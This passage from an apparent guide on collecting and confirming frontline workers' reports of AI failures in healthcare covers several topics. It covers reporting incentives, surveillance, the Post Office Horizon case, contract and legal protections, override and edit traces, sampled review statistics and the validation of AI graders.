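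The FAA promises not to seek these reports, and not to use them or anything derived from them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must use the stamped strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

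Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, and AOPA says they often file for the sake of this waiver. The number of reports must depend partly on how often pilots fear a penalty, so it is no better a measure of safety than a hospital's count. The waiver covers only penalties from the FAA and does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, which is a good reason for pilots to trust it.

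A hospital could copy much of this. The people who receive reports of AI failures should have no say over the reporter's pay, shifts or discipline, which rules out the line manager. They could keep the reporter's name until they have no more questions and then delete it, so the hospital wouldn't have to choose between confidential and anonymous reports. After deleting the name, they couldn't reply to the reporter personally, so they would have to post the outcome where all staff could read it.

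Deleting the reporter's name gives less protection with AI than in aviation, because a manager can often use the system's logs to identify the nurse who accepted a wrong dose. The FAA's promise to limit how it uses the information is more useful to copy.

### Surveillance

Managers can grade workers using the same logs that help engineers investigate errors. Seven current and former nurses from Kaiser Permanente's telephone advice lines described this kind of monitoring in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), saying that managers routinely criticise nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes. Pa Vue, a nurse who has attended performance meetings as a union representative, reported seeing colleagues receive lower scores for going against the software's recommendation. If that is right, a nurse can be marked down even for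 a correct override. Kaiser says that it does not use average call time to assess performance, and that people review the results of any monitoring tools.

A survey by the market research firm Black Book Research suggests the problem extends beyond Kaiser. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that the firm polled 202 American nurses in August 2026. Sixty-five per cent felt that at least one AI system was watching or tracking them, and 51% said their employer used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss.

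TechTarget does not explain how Black Book chose the 202 nurses, and even with a random sample of that size, each percentage could be off by about seven points. The survey asked about willingness to report, so it cannot show that the number of reports fell. It also cannot show that surveillance made nurses less willing, because it had no comparison group of nurses who worked without AI. Still, if close to a third of nurses have become less willing to report near misses, a deployer will lose many of its most useful reports.

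Fifty-two percent of the nurses said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid a negative flag. An engineer who studies the logs to learn how nurses use the system will therefore partly be studying what they do to avoid being flagged.

One remedy is to keep reports and override records out of individual performance reviews. A hospital must still be able to act if a nurse repeatedly rejects sound warnings and patients suffer, but it can do so through its ordinary clinical review, using evidence from patients' records instead of the reporting channel. There is little direct evidence that keeping these records out of performance reviews would increase reporting. Researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities have linked performance monitoring in call centres to emotional exhaustion, but they did not study whether it discourages workers from reporting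 problems.

### Lack of time

Anita Tucker, a former manufacturing engineer, worked with Edmondson on a study of how nurses deal with everyday problems such as missing drugs or supplies. She expected the nurses to look for causes, as the factory workers she had trained did. The hospitals in the study had good reputations for nursing or quality improvement. But the 26 nurses she observed each ran into nearly one problem an hour on average. They found a quick fix and moved on in 93% of cases, and mentioned the problem to someone who might prevent it from recurring in only 7%. At nearly one problem an hour, a nurse would run into about 12 in a 12-hour shift, and a five-minute report on each would take an hour.

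AI systems can add to this load. In the Black Book survey, 63% of nurses said AI tools had brought new tasks without removing old ones. Kaiser's advice nurses told The Markup that they once had about ten minutes between calls to finish their notes, and now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. Nurses need more time than that to describe an AI error properly.

Deployers should therefore pay for the time that reporting takes and exclude it from any productivity measure. Ten minutes a week for each of 40 workers is less than seven hours in total. Deployers also need to arrange cover for workers who attend interviews and workshops, or their colleagues will have to do the extra work. Neither Tucker's study nor the Black Book survey tested whether paid time leads to more reports, and paid time may not be enough. Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses also saw asking for help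 as a weakness, and thought it rude to tell busy colleagues in another department that they might have caused a problem.

### No answer to earlier reports

A worker who reports a fault and hears nothing will reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time. Some nurses interviewed for the AI Now report said they had nobody to tell. HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, uses an AI system called Timpani to schedule nurses at more than 130 hospitals. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, identified in the report as Luke, said that nobody at his workplace could change its schedules. A team in Nashville controlled them, and he could reach that team only through the Timpani app. Others said the system had assigned them six shifts in a row or ignored requests for days off, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero.

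HCA says that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override the schedules. This and Luke's account could both be true if his managers have that power but do not use it or have not told him about it. HCA could check by counting how often managers at his hospital have changed a schedule.

Wells and Park based their report on eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, held between April and June 2026, and a September workshop attended by about 60 people. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against how hospitals use AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are. HCA replied that comments from 16 union members are not a reasonable way to measure the system's effect, and that its staff get 98% of their shift preferences.

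HCA is right that 16 people are too few to measure an effect on its roughly 100,000 nurses, but granting 98% of preferences does not rule out a fault. The other 2% amounts to 20,000 refusals per million preferences, and these could be concentrated in a few units.

The remedy is to answer every report when it arrives and again when someone has decided what to do. The second answer may be that nothing will change, as long as it gives the reason. Edmondson warned in an interview with Harvard Magazine that an insincere invitation to speak can silence staff even more effectively than open authoritarianism. A deployer without enough staff to answer every report should start the programme on one ward, where it can keep up.

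### What happened to the Post Office's branch operators

The British Post Office often responded to branch operators' reports about its Horizon accounting system by blaming the operators. Horizon was conventional software with no AI, which Fujitsu supplied and maintained and the Post Office introduced nationwide from 1999. It calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and if a branch's cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

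Bugs in Horizon made some of these shortfalls appear when no money was missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000 and followed the instructions, but the shortfall doubled. Operators had too little access to Horizon's data to trace the cause. At the end of an accounting period, they could use the screen to pay a shortfall or accept it as a debt, but not to dispute it. Many paid from their savings or with borrowed money. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could keep trading, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting.

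Many operators later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. They worked in separate branches and had no shared record of complaints, so they could not easily check. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the operators could not see it. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had affected dozens of branches. Their notes record a concern that telling branches about it could help operators blame Horizon for other shortfalls and affect court cases. The operators' federation publicly defended the system. The High Court later found that the federation was not independent of the Post Office, which funded it.

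In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven operators. That year the former subpostmaster Alan Bates and others formed a campaign group, and 555 people later sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had often done so. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing the case. By then, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some had gone to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single day in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

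The operators had good reason to report false shortfalls, because each one cost them money, and there was a helpline they could call. But the Post Office pursued each shortfall as an individual operator's debt, even though similar calls from other branches were evidence that the Horizon software might be at fault. It could also recover money if the operator was to blame, whereas a fault in Horizon would damage confidence in its system.

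An organisation that deploys AI can repeat this on a smaller scale if it blames each wrong dose in an AI-drafted note on one doctor's careless reading. To prevent that, it can publish a list of suspected faults, with the number of reports about each, and tell anyone who reports a problem how many others have described something similar. Someone who gains nothing from blaming the worker should decide whether the worker or the system was at fault.

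### Fear of training a replacement

When workers say on a report form what the system should have produced, they also give the supplier what it needs to train the system to do more of their job. Workers could reasonably worry about this.

In February 2026, 12 nurses at Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, returned from a strike to their jobs reviewing whether patients needed care and whether insurance covered it. They had to start using a Datavant tool that speeds up sending patient information to insurers. They thought it was there to clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it afterwards. Montefiore laid off all 12 in July. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that the nurses believe AI replaced them. The hospital denies this and says Datavant's tools are a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Truthdig does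 not suggest that the nurses' corrections trained the tool, but nurses elsewhere who hear the story may well hesitate to correct the AI tools they use.

A deployer can limit in writing what it and the supplier may do with workers' reports. For example, it could allow the reports to be used for testing and repair, but require the workers' agreement before anyone uses them to automate more of the job. It could also promise that for a fixed period, such as two years, it won't cut jobs because of anything learned through the programme. None of the nursing evidence here tests whether such promises make people more willing to report. An employer that already expects to cut the jobs should not make such promises, because breaking one would discredit its others, including those about blame.

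### Who should control the programme

National Nurses United accepts that AI might help nurses, but it has opposed the way hospitals deploy AI earlier and more forcefully than most American unions. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that many others ask for a part in deployment without rejecting the technology. The American Nurses Association, a professional body, wants guardrails led by nurses, and its panel said nurses must have final authority in all care decisions. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the association's parent organisation, also wants bedside nurses to help choose and govern the tools. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs a nurse who works in triage as well as one who specialises in computer systems.

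Employers largely agree that clinicians should make the final decisions about a patient's care. Kaiser says so, as does the California Hospital Association, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Employers are less willing to share control of the tools. Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of the AI systems it uses. HCA says its clinical and nursing leaders led the design of Timpani, but Goettl wants bedside nurses to have a larger role.

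Unions have begun to collect their own information. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions runs a "see something, say something" campaign that asks workers to report any new AI they come across, because, the coalition says, managers often introduce AI without telling workers. A union's list is a useful check on the employer's, but a union has reasons to stress failures, especially during contract talks.

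A union doesn't have the logs or control the system, so the deployer has to run the programme day to day. It should work with a committee that includes frontline workers chosen by their colleagues or union. These workers should see every report, with names removed, and what the deployer did about it. They need to be independent of the deployer, as the history of the subpostmasters' federation shows. If the committee thinks the deployer has wrongly dismissed a report, it should be able to send the case to someone outside the organisation.

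### Contract clauses and legal protection

A promise in a staff handbook can lapse when the manager who made it leaves, so unions try to put protections into contracts. In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified three-year contracts that give them a say in how the company introduces technology such as AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. Those contracts were still in force when HCA nurses complained to Wells and Park about Timpani, although those nurses may work at other hospitals. Kaiser's contract with the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, requires it to notify the union of new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes fails to do so.

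A right to "a say" is hard to enforce because nobody can tell when an employer has violated it. More specific clauses could require 30 days' notice of any new AI system, an hour of paid time each month for reporting, and an answer to each report within two weeks. They could also bar the employer from using reports in performance reviews. Both sides could then check whether the employer had complied.

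California came close to protecting overrides by law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom decided on three bills that affect workers who disagree with an AI system (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026).

| Bill | What it means for a worker who disagrees with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health care providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff use independent judgement when AI informs care | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
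| SB 947 | Employers cannot discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of software output alone, or use such software to retaliate against workers for exercising their rights | Signed; takes effect in July 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Employers could not have retaliated against staff for following or rejecting an AI system's clinical output | Vetoed |

Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed AB 1979, saying its definition of AI was too broad, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). World Journal reports that the California Hospital Association was neutral on the law.

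The vetoed bill would have done the most for people who report errors. According to CalMatters' summary, it would have given workers the right to complain to the state's labor commissioner about retaliation and to see an inventory of the clinical AI systems their employer uses. It would also have stopped suppliers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the system. In National Nurses United's view, that provision would have prevented companies from scapegoating nurses.

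Newsom objected that it was impractical to test, as the bill required, whether retaliation was "solely based on" the worker's decision about the AI output, and that the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both are real difficulties. An employer can usually find a second reason to discipline someone, and a nurse who overrides an AI system may be wrong. Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code already bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain to them about the quality of care. That should cover many reports of AI errors, but it is less clear that it covers a nurse who overrides a recommendation without complaining.

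A contract can avoid Newsom's second objection by having a panel of clinicians, some chosen by the employer and some by the union, decide whether an override was reasonable. The panel should judge the override by what the worker knew at the time. Adam Hart did not know whether the dialysis patient had sepsis when he refused to give her fluids, but he could see the catheter and explain the danger.

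## Finding the failures that nobody reports

Workers who correct an error without reporting it often leave a trace, such as a rejected alert or a changed sentence. A deployer can search these traces for faults and ask workers to review a planned sample of outputs for errors that left no trace.

### What an override can mean

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from hospital alerts that follow fixed rules and don't use AI. The software usually lets staff type a comment when they override an alert. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compared these comments with those from a dedicated feedback tool at two large American hospital groups, Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt. The tool showed smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert, and clicking one opened a comment box. Between January 2019 and June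 2022, staff left 2,639 comments through the tool and 623,270 while overriding alerts.

One override comment exposed a fault that had caused many false alarms. An alert warned anaesthetists when a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the past 24 hours. Someone overrode it, commenting that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

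Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) looked for such faults systematically. In *Cranky comments*, they report that the comments staff left when overriding alerts revealed malfunctions in 26% of active alert rules at their hospital group. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, the idea came from a student researcher reading through overrides, who happened to notice odd comments that led to the discovery of five broken alerts. Aaron and colleagues suggest that hospitals with few staff to read comments search them for a list of irritable words.

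An override does not prove that the system made an error. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (60%), but in 650 of those overrides they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". They may have thought the alert was reasonable and wanted to check something before acting on it.

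A sudden rise in overrides can also have a cause outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of a Mayo Clinic alert that warned when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The researchers learned from interviews with clinical staff and managers that the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time. They also learned that the alert had been meant for infection control administrators, and that the bedside nurses who received it did not think the task was theirs. They recommended showing it only to the administrators.

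Workers can also be wrong to override. And, as in Allegheny County, an override prompted by a fault can look like ordinary professional judgement.

### How a one-tap reason helps

A short list of reasons can separate some of these meanings and takes a second or two to answer. For an AI sepsis alert, the buttons might be "wrong for this patient", "already done", "will do later" and "not my patient". Only the first suggests that the model made a mistake. Many taps on "not my patient" would mean that the alert is reaching the wrong people, which retraining the model won't fix.

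Reasons for overriding an alert should describe the case. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, the most common reason for an override was "physician approved override", at 43.3%, which identifies who made the decision but not why. Staff chose no reason for another 37.7%. They typed something for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

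A tap also can't replace a comment. At Mass General Brigham, about two-thirds of the 6,028 clicks on a face came without a comment, and the team did not investigate those because it had too little information. Taps are useful for sorting thousands of overrides, and someone can then read the comments in the most worrying group or ask the workers what happened.

### Edits, repeated queries and workarounds

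When AI drafts text, the deployer can compare each draft with the version the worker approved. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, did this for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Software marked every changed word, and the researchers grouped the changes into 713 edits. Of these, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. One example changes the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 milligrams.

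We can't count all 713 as AI errors, because clinicians also edit drafts for other reasons. For a companion study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, members of the same group asked 30 clinicians why they edit. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, but 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements and 26 wanted a shorter or more professional note. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Clinicians also had to correct a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Both edits change only a few words, so reviewers can't judge an edit's importance by its size. Software can pick out edits to drug names, doses and words such as "no" or "denies" for reviewers to check first.

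Repeated queries and workarounds are just as ambiguous. A worker who asks a chat assistant the same question three times may have received two wrong answers, or may want a shorter one. Nurses sometimes override an automated drug cabinet to get a medicine before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of such cabinets, reports that queues and confusion about the rules can both lead nurses to do this.

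| Trace | How it could reveal an AI error | Another explanation | Reasons to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The alert or recommendation was wrong | The worker will act later, or it reached the wrong person | Wrong; already done; later; not mine |
| Edit to a draft | The draft had a false statement or an omission | The worker prefers another style or needs wording for billing | Wrong; missing; style; billing or legal |
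| Repeated query | The earlier answer was wrong or incomplete | The worker wants more detail, or the facts have changed | Wrong; incomplete; unclear; new information |
| Workaround | The system cannot handle this kind of case | There is a queue, a slow connection or an unclear rule | Can't do this case; too slow; unsure of the rule |

Asking workers for a reason after every edit would soon annoy them, so a deployer could ask after one edit in 20, or only when an edit changes a dose. Workers who fear that the logs will be used against them may tap whichever reason looks safest.

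### Patchwork

Workers sometimes make up for an AI system's failures in ways that never appear in its logs. In *Patchwork*, Fox and colleagues (2023) observed and interviewed frontline workers at two American sites where people handle waste, as AI and robots were rapidly introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers were constantly adjusting, troubleshooting and repairing the machines. The researchers call this labour "patchwork", which they define as the human work that fills the gap between what AI is supposed to do and what it actually does.

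Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), a newsletter article by one of the researchers who use the term, gives examples. Airport janitors follow floor-cleaning robots and mop up the water they spill, so that passengers don't slip. When robotic arms at recycling plants jam and miss objects, human sorters take over to keep the line running. Government staff deal with frustrated people whose questions a chatbot could not answer, and find mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits.

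These workers make a system look better than it is, as the restaurant crew did by quietly keeping to their own schedule. If the deployer then cuts staff because the system seems to be working well, the failures will become visible all at once.

One way to uncover patchwork is to ask workers to record, for a week, each time they prepare something for the system, restart it or clean up after it, and how long it takes. Even ten minutes a day for each of 40 workers adds up to almost one full-time job. The records also show which failure takes up the most time. The two sites cannot show how common patchwork is elsewhere, so a deployer needs its own figures.

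### Why accepted outputs need checking too

Overrides, edits and patchwork all begin with someone noticing a problem. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists can gradually notice less. The year-long study examined software that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients at a five-site North American hospital group. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans.

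Planning became 15% faster, and an administrator called the figures "exactly what success looks like". But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, "even when they're not perfect". A senior doctor admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers did not find that these habits led to bad plans, and much of the evidence is people's own impressions. But if specialists began to accept bad plans, they would override the AI less often, and a manager could mistake that for an improvement.

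Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 recommendations. Workers reject 500, of which 200 are wrong. They accept the other 9,500, of which 3%, or 285, are wrong. A team that reviews only the rejected recommendations will miss more than half of the errors, including all those that workers found convincing. The missed errors are the most likely to cause harm, because someone acted on them.

### A structured review, step by step

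A structured review is planned checking of a chosen sample of AI outputs by workers, using agreed criteria. It has six steps.

1. **Decide what counts as a case.** For an AI scribe, a case could be one visit. For an alert system, it should be one patient, whether or not an alert appeared. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect, and a sample of alerts cannot contain any.
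2. **Draw two samples and keep them separate.** The random sample comes from all cases, including those workers accepted, and shows how often the system fails. The other sample comes from overrides and heavy edits, and supplies more examples of failures to study.
3. **Have workers describe the errors in their own words.** They compare each output with the evidence, such as a recording of the visit, without knowing whether a colleague accepted it. A ready-made list of errors at this stage would steer them towards failures that someone has already thought of.
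4. **Group the descriptions into categories.** "No stop date for the prednisone" and "doesn't say how to come off it" could both go under "incomplete medication instructions". Guo and colleagues stopped finding new types of edit after about 70 notes.
5. **Agree on criteria.** A criterion turns a category into a test, such as "a nurse could tell from the note which dose the patient should take on any given day". Several workers apply the criteria to the same cases, discuss their disagreements and reword anything unclear.
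6. **Grade the cases.** Workers grade separately and also rate severity. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

In the example of 10,000 recommendations, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors, and a sample of 300 rejected recommendations would contain about 120. A manager who combined the samples would find 135 errors in 600 cases and report an error rate of 22%, when the true rate is just under 5%.

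One person would need over 22 hours to review 300 notes at 4.5 minutes each, the average time clinicians needed to edit an AI-drafted note in a simulation cited by *For the record*. Listening to recordings would take much longer. A small deployer could spread the work over several months, as long as the system doesn't change in the meantime.

### What a clean sample proves

If workers review 300 random cases and find no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because rare failures could easily be absent from a sample of that size. If the system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that all 300 are free of failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0099, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 1%. If the true rate were any higher, workers would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures in 300 cases. Dividing 3 by the number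 of cases gives almost the same limit.

A failure rate of 1% may still be too high, because at 50,000 uses a year it would mean 500 failures. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 1,000, workers would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 2%. The result applies to cases as a whole. A sample of 300 sepsis alerts might include only one or two dialysis patients, so a deployer worried about a particular group needs a separate sample of that group.

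### Whether reviewers agree

If two reviewers apply the same criteria differently, the failure rate depends on who grades the outputs. Suppose each reviewer flags 20 of the same 100 outputs, and 14 of those are flagged by both. Each has flagged six that the other passed, and both have passed the remaining 74, so they agree on 14 + 74 = 88 outputs, or 88%.

That figure is flattering because most outputs are fine, so the reviewers would often agree by luck. If each flagged 20 outputs at random, both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for an agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

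κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625, or about 0.63

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. In Guo and colleagues' study, pairs of coders averaged 0.568 after training and two rounds of practice, so a deployer should not expect reviewers to agree on everything. The 12 outputs on which the two reviewers disagreed are the best ones to discuss, because one reviewer may have missed something or the criterion may be vague.

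A high kappa does not prove that the reviewers are right, because two reviewers who accept the same plausible error still agree.

### Estimating how many failures remain

Two searches of the same cases can also give a rough idea of how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many animals in the next catch are marked.

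Suppose one team searches a set of cases and finds 30 failures. Another team searches the same cases independently and finds 40, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding the failures the first team missed, its 40 failures are 40% of the total, which suggests about 100 failures in all (30 × 40 / 12). Together the teams have found 58 different failures, so about 42 remain.

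The estimate is too low if the searches tend to miss the same things. Suppose the cases contain another 100 failures that look so plausible that neither team could recognise them. The teams' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 100, although the true total is 200. Some failures are easier to find than others for almost everyone, so two teams of similar people will usually underestimate the total. They will also underestimate it if they share notes. If the second team had looked at the first team's list and found 20 of the same failures instead of 12, the estimate would drop to 60.

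Using searches with different weaknesses helps. For example, nurses could read the notes while an analyst compares the drug doses with pharmacy records. But if each search mostly finds a different kind of failure, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With only 12 matches, chance also affects the estimate. Eight matches would have given 150, and 16 would have given 75. The safest use of the result is as a sign of whether to keep looking.

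### Experts on a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to turn experts' judgement into criteria. In the summer of 2025, one of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. She observed about 71 hours of the team's work and interviewed its three developers, along with teaching consultants who had contributed their expertise.

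The developers first wrote their own grading criteria from online advice, but decided these were too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts revised the criteria and compared their own opinions of the chatbot's answers with scores from an AI grader, a language model that applies written criteria to another model's output. The experts disagreed with some of the scores and made the criteria more descriptive. But they made only small changes because they could not rerun the grader during the session to see whether the new wording helped.

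The experts also found the task confusing and kept judging the chatbot when the developers wanted them to judge the criteria. One asked to see the criteria beforehand, and another wanted to change the wording and see the new scores immediately, both of which a deployer could easily arrange.

Grading was harder to sustain. The experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason, and they soon found this too tedious. The developers took over, believing that they had learned how the experts would judge. They also used the AI grader, but adding to its instructions could change its scores.

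The team's developers considered dropping a criterion if nearly all the answers scored perfectly on it, because it did not help them compare two models. That makes sense for choosing a model, but it would be dangerous in a deployed system. Nearly all answers should score perfectly on a criterion such as "does not mix up two patients", and a deployer needs to keep it to detect when scores fall.

The study covered one team at one university and ended before the chatbot was in regular use. It cannot show whether the experts' criteria caught more failures than the developers' would have. It is better evidence of the practical problems, especially fatigue. One expert writing example conversations for the team could manage only two or three at a time. These problems are likely to be worse for a nurse who grades notes at the end of a shift.

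### Auditing with AI assistance

AI can take over some of this tedious work, but it can also influence the people it helps. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) tested both effects by asking 71 students at an American university to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI assistance, and about half started with the AI. The AI suggested test messages, pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafted a report for the student to edit.

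The average share of messages that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% without AI assistance to 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with assistance, six did worse, and 35 found nothing either way. Students also tried more approaches with assistance, averaging 3.3 each instead of 2.5. As a group, though, they covered every approach on the researchers' list even without AI.

The increase in failures is less certain than it looks, because the students decided whether a message had exposed one. When they had assistance, they decided after seeing the AI's verdict, so they may have found more failures or just become readier to call something a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the replies without knowing which condition each came from.

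The students changed little of what the AI wrote. The AI flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same failure type in 264 of those. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unedited. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful, so they cannot always have agreed that the chatbot had failed when they kept the AI's label. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when using AI. A manager receiving these reports could not tell which ones a person had really considered.

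Some students also began writing messages in the style of the AI's suggestions. If several reviewers start from the same suggestions, they may miss the same failures, and an estimate based on the overlap between their searches will be too low.

The researchers then interviewed four people who evaluate AI in online retail. These evaluators wanted to know what the audit had covered and to be able to repeat a successful test after a repair. They also wanted to check the auditing AI, including whether its suggestions were out of date or repetitive.

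The students were not frontline workers and had not seen the chatbot fail in daily use. A nurse would probably have stronger opinions about an AI scribe's notes, but could also be more tired. The simplest precaution is to have workers write down their own verdict before they see the AI's.

### When an AI grader can extend workers' judgement

An AI grader is most useful when workers have agreed on a specific criterion and the grader has all the information needed to apply it. Given recordings of the visits, it could check thousands of notes for a missing steroid dose. But the recordings would not show that a patient looked confused, or that the clinic's nurses rely on a part of the note that seems unimportant. The grader is also poor at finding new kinds of failure, because it checks for what the criteria describe. If it is similar to the model that wrote the notes, it may miss that model's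 plausible errors.

Before relying on a grader, the deployer should compare its grades with workers' grades on cases that weren't used to write or adjust its instructions. Suppose workers have graded 200 random notes and found failures in 20. The grader catches 16 of those 20 failures (80%) but also flags nine of the 180 notes that the workers passed (5%). The workers should recheck those nine, which may be false alarms or failures they missed.

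If the grader performs equally well on 10,000 similar notes, it will flag about 1,250, of which 800 are real failures. Workers can then read 1,250 notes instead of 10,000, but they will miss about 200 failures in the other 8,750. The 80% detection rate is based on only 20 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Adding known failures from the sample of overrides and edits would make the estimate more precise, but only for failures that workers tend to notice.

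The grader might catch every wrong drug name but miss most omissions, and an overall percentage can hide this. The deployer should therefore compare the grader's verdicts with workers' verdicts separately for each type of error and for important groups of patients. It should also run the grader twice on the same notes to see whether the verdicts change. If the grader agrees with workers about as well as they agree with each other, it may be good enough to sort notes for them to read. If workers disagree with each other about a criterion, the deployer should revise it before giving it to a grader.

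The deployer has to repeat the comparison whenever someone changes the grader's model or instructions. Otherwise, a drop in failures could mean either that the scribe has improved or that the grader now misses more of them. Workers should also keep reading a random sample of the notes the grader passed. In this example, 100 such notes should contain about two failures. If workers find ten, either the grader has got worse or the scribe has started to fail in a way the criteria don't cover.

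## Turning reports into a confirmed failure mode

Workers' reports, overrides and reviews give a deployer many descriptions of apparent problems. Someone then has to find out which problems are failure modes and which are single errors.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting*, by Dai and colleagues, proposes a general framework with three parts. People report specific experiences with a particular system. Whoever runs the channel combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. Certain results then lead to action. For example, the combined reports might show that a hospital's AI scribe tends to make errors with drugs that patients take on a schedule. The hospital would then tell the supplier and give clinicians guidelines for using the scribe. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, usually lack the second part because developers resolve each report separately.

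A deployer should decide in advance which results will lead to which actions. Otherwise, a manager can explain away each pattern as it appears. The framework is still mostly a proposal. Dai and colleagues know of no public channel of this kind for AI in mainstream use, and they warn that reports may be too biased or too few to use.

### Sorting by urgency and removing duplicates

Someone should read each report the day it arrives and pick out the urgent ones. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a process for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in which a team groups failures by type before scoring their risk, ranking them and sending the most urgent for investigation. Grouping first makes sense when software can do it immediately, but a hospital that groups its reports once a month can't wait until then to find the urgent ones.

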